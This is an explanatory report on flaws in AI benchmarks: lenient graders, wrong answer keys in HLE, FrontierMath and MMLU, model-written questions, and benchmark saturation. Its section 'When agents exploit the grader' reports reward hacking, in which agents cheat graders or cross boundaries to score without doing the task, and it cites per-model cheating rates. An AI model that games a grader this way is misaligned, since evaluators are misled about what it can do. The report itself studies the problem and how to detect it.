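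Plausible but wrong work is harder to prepare, but it can reveal more. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, includes a question about the total time for a walk followed by a drive, and the correct answer is 63 minutes. One agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8, for a total of 53, and the model judge marked it correct. Zhu and colleagues wrote additional tests for KernelBench, a benchmark of short programs for graphics chips, and found that the original tests had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. The stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, exposed the same kind of weakness.

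Some graders reject correct work, so the known correct solution belongs on the list too. In one part of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the live websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Running a reference solution automatically every month would catch such changes. These findings describe the benchmarks as of 2025, and their designers may have fixed some of the problems since.

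### When agents exploit the grader

A trivial agent passes a weak check by accident. Capable agents sometimes find such weaknesses and exploit them to get a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model can appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task.

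Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing boundaries that the agent should respect, as well as fooling a scoring system. The rates also come from its own scenarios, so they don't show how much cheating raises scores on other benchmarks.

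When models cheat at different rates, a weak grader inflates some models' scores more than others. Suppose two models can each honestly complete half of a benchmark's tasks, and the grader accepts every attempt to cheat. If one model cheats on 60% of the tasks it can't do and the other on 1%, they score 80% and 50.5%, a gap due entirely to cheating.

Tests before release can't rule out cheating, since a later model may find a weakness in the grader that the designers missed. Designers therefore need to read a sample of the runs that passed, particularly when a new model's score jumps or when it solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. If they find cheating, they should count those runs as failures, fix the grader and regrade older models' saved work so that every score on the leaderboard is based on the same rules.

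## How are questions written and checked, and how many answer keys are wrong?

A grader can follow its rules exactly and still mark a right answer wrong if the answer key is mistaken. Audits have found such mistakes in several of the best-known benchmarks. The share of flawed questions ranges from a few percent in MMLU to more than 40% in FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder to check.

### Building Humanity's Last Exam

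The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025, when leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly complete process for building the benchmark, with one weak stage.

The designers first decided to measure expert-level academic knowledge and reasoning with questions that have one short answer. They asked contributors for questions that were precise, solvable and hard to answer with a web search. Nearly 1,000 people took part, most of them researchers or holders of graduate degrees. A prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

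Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a written explanation, and several leading models immediately attempted the question. A question with a word or a number as its answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

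Experts then reviewed the questions in two rounds. In the first they suggested improvements, and in the second the organisers and a group of reviewers chose which questions to keep. But reviewers did not have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes, which is rarely long enough to find a wrong sign in a long derivation, though it is enough to notice a vague question.

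Blind review is stricter, because the reviewer has to solve the question without seeing the key. Kelly and colleagues did this for Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions. Four people who had neither written nor reviewed a question answered it with pen and paper, and another person compared their answers with the key. The team dropped 64 of 315 questions because fewer than three of the four people got them right. The typical question took a minute and a half, so the solving took only a few dozen hours in total. The same check on HLE would have needed specialists in dozens of subjects, some of them working for hours on a single question.

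After the release, the HLE team ran a bug bounty, which rewarded people for reporting errors, and had students fully solve a sample of the questions. The set shrank from 3,000 questions to 2,500. The team also held back a private set, which can reveal when a model has only memorised the public questions. It then started HLE-Rolling, a version updated as people report errors and add questions.

### How many HLE questions are flawed?

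Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of HLE's answers. Outside audits found more problems. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI agents for research, compared biology and chemistry answers with the published literature. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole set at Alibaba. They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own experts made the final decision. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, mostly from Yale, examine the 98 of 202 text-only physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt.

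| Audit | Questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | A sample of the set | Experts disagree with 15.4% of answers |
| Phan and colleagues | Health questions | 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry, text only | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain |
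| Ansari and colleagues | Physics, text only | At least 86 of 202 flawed (43%) |

The audits define a flaw differently. An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right. Many of Zhai and colleagues' repairs fix ambiguous wording rather than a wrong key. Ansari and colleagues count a question as flawed if it omits an assumption needed to determine the answer.

Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the old and new versions. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer key had been wrong. If scores on the other items barely changed, about a quarter of the items compared must have had such an error. This rough estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure.

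### FrontierMath's second version

When FrontierMath came out in 2024, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. The corrected version followed on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

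| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

The research-level problems in Tier 4 had errors about as often as those in Tiers 1 to 3, but they were harder to fix. Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the others. Models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar.

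The first estimate was probably so low because reading a solution is much easier than finding one independently. The errors may have lasted because all but 12 of the problems are private. This protects against contamination but keeps outsiders from finding mistakes, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. By contrast, HLE's public questions were independently audited several times in little more than a year.

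Version numbers let readers track such corrections. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so the staff regraded saved answers. The other problem was itself wrong, so they corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. They then adjusted the scores and changed the version number to 1.1.4. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 is a version 1 score, so it isn't comparable with another model's score on version 2.

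### Wrong keys in MMLU

MMLU's questions are much easier to check, and it has fewer errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts re-examined. The paper estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, counting unclear wording as well as wrong keys. Errors are spread very unevenly across subjects, and 57% of the re-examined virology questions had one. Some mistakes are clerical, such as a key that gives C where the original exam gave B.

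Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried a cheaper method in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 69 where all 12 chose the same option and the key gave another. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of those 63. The other six remain unresolved.

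One question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer in the key is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already recorded 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new. The models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in these questions, so the method missed 51 known errors, or 60%. Together, the two reviews found 114 wrong keys in the 5,406 questions, about 2%. Each review missed errors that the other found, so the true number is probably higher.

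### Why errors gather where models fail

When an answer key is wrong, a model that answers the question correctly is marked wrong. As models make fewer real mistakes, wrong keys account for a growing share of their apparent failures. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items had wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, and all 50 of its apparent failures would come from those keys.

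| Sound items the model solves | Real failures | Failures from wrong keys | Wrong keys as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The benchmark is the same in every row, and only 5% of its keys are wrong. Someone studying the strongest model's failures to learn what it can't do would mostly find the designers' mistakes. Even a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%.

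Screening questions against models before release has the same effect. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts to write an HLE question had a wrong key, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed the screen, because the models' answers wouldn't have matched the key. They would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The real number is unknown, and many attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, but screening against models can turn an ordinary error rate among contributors into a very high one. The prizes went to questions that had passed this screen.

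In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues traced 194 of 308 errors across six benchmarks to a flawed question or answer key, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. One flawed question requires calculating the energy of a magnetic system but doesn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of HLE rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, but removing questions could account for the whole rise. A score of 47.3% on the original 202 questions is about 95.5 right answers, which would be 82% of the 116 questions that remained. The auditors checked only questions that the model had failed, so any wrong keys that it had matched stayed in. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and other condensed matter, gives better evidence of the model's ability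 because experts checked every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grader.

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) avoided the selection problem by including questions that models had solved. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing any other model's answer, and it chose its own answer before rating each key.

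| How the tested models had done | Keys checked | Keys faulted |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All 12 wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |

Removing all 125 faulted questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. As with FrontierMath, the errors matter little for deciding which model is best, but much more for claims about what models can't do. One weakness of the table is that the auditor is itself a language model and will tend to agree with other models. It should therefore find fewer faults where they match the key and more where they don't, even if the real errors were spread evenly. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

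### Can models correct the keys?

Checking every question by hand is too expensive for a benchmark the size of MMLU, so auditors use models' results to decide which questions to check. For example, researchers in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, went back to the original exams for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on a picture or referred to another question.

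A more general method is to look for items whose results don't fit the rest of the benchmark. An item may be flawed if weak models solve it and strong ones fail it. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* sorts the flaws found this way into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults. One benchmark's grader expected "$5" and rejected both "5 dollars" and "$5.00", according to Stanford University (2025).

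All of these methods only identify suspicious items. Replacing a key whenever every model rejects it would be risky, even though that rule would have been right in 61 of Yue and Vance's 63 resolved cases. Models learn from much of the same text and make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on questions about images. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, against 26% to 27% by chance. Agreement among 12 models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent experts.

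The EU sometimes publishes a regulation with an error and corrects it later, but copies of the first text remain online. For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), researchers wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the two versions and put them to five models. When a model committed to one version, it gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous answer. For example, they said that a certain test for plastics that touch food is optional, but the corrected law makes it mandatory. If a benchmark had the right answers to these three questions, all five models would have disagreed with its key, and automatically changing the key to match them would have made it wrong.

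Agreement among answers is least reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions. Where all eight agreed, they were wrong on 13% to 22% of questions in three ordinary benchmarks and on 79% in a much harder one. "Wrong" here means different from the answer key, so the key may be at fault in some cases. Showing the models documents with evidence against their answer helped distinguish wrong agreement from correct agreement. Wrong agreement broke down 14% to 27% of the time, and correct agreement 3% to 6%. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of 746 shared answers.

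If maintainers use models' answers to settle disputed keys, the benchmark gradually comes to measure how closely a new model agrees with older ones, and a model that correctly answers a question the older ones got wrong would lose points. Maintainers can guard against this by having an expert solve the question before seeing the key or the models' answer, and by changing a key only when a source or derivation supports the change. They should also check a random sample of items where the models' answers match the key, because an audit of failures alone can only raise scores.

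### Questions written by models

Models can also write the questions. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) first just asked GPT-4o mini for questions at a range of difficulty levels. Its questions were less varied in wording and content than those in benchmarks made by people, and more of their answer keys were wrong. The model also had little control over difficulty, which the researchers measured by comparing each question's difficulty label with how often a panel of models got it wrong.

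| Source of the difficulty label | Correlation with actual error rate |
|---|---|
| The level the model was told to write for | Near zero |
| The model's own rating of the finished question | 0.089 |
| How often the model's own answers differ from the key | 0.415 |

These figures are for questions on language understanding. They are consistent with the results from FLAME, where questions written to be "hard" turned out to range from easy to hard.

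Yuan and colleagues then built a better system, BenchMaker. It checks each step while writing, uses the third kind of label, and shows the model the hardest questions so far as examples to surpass. Across 21 models, scores on its questions correlated at 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Each question cost half a cent. Even a correlation this high, over such a wide range of models, is weak evidence of how well the questions separate the best few.

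The third label is flawed because a question gets the highest possible difficulty if its key is wrong and the model keeps giving the right answer. BenchMaker tries to catch this by comparing the reasoning behind the key with the reasoning behind the model's most common answer. But the same model decides which is right, so a mistake it makes consistently will end up in the key. Even with this check, BenchMaker's keys were slightly less accurate than those of human-made benchmarks.

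### Which benchmarks last?

Even a benchmark with perfect keys can saturate. The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, which found high or very high saturation in 29, also looked at which features go with it. Their index runs from 0 to 1:

saturation = *e*^(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The standard error uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that huge benchmarks don't dominate. For a benchmark with 10,000 items, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88%, this gives an index of 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the actual number of items, the index would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same band on their five-band scale, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar. The comparisons between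 benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

Age and size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, and those with more items were less so. Using open-ended questions instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age. That supports paying for experts, but the evidence is only observational, and the study lists one of its examples, BIG-Bench Hard, as unsaturated despite the nearly perfect scores mentioned earlier.

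Hiding the test data did not help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the sample could easily miss a large benefit. For example, if privacy cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time. There is also no reason to expect privacy to prevent saturation altogether, since models can get better at a task without seeing the test questions.
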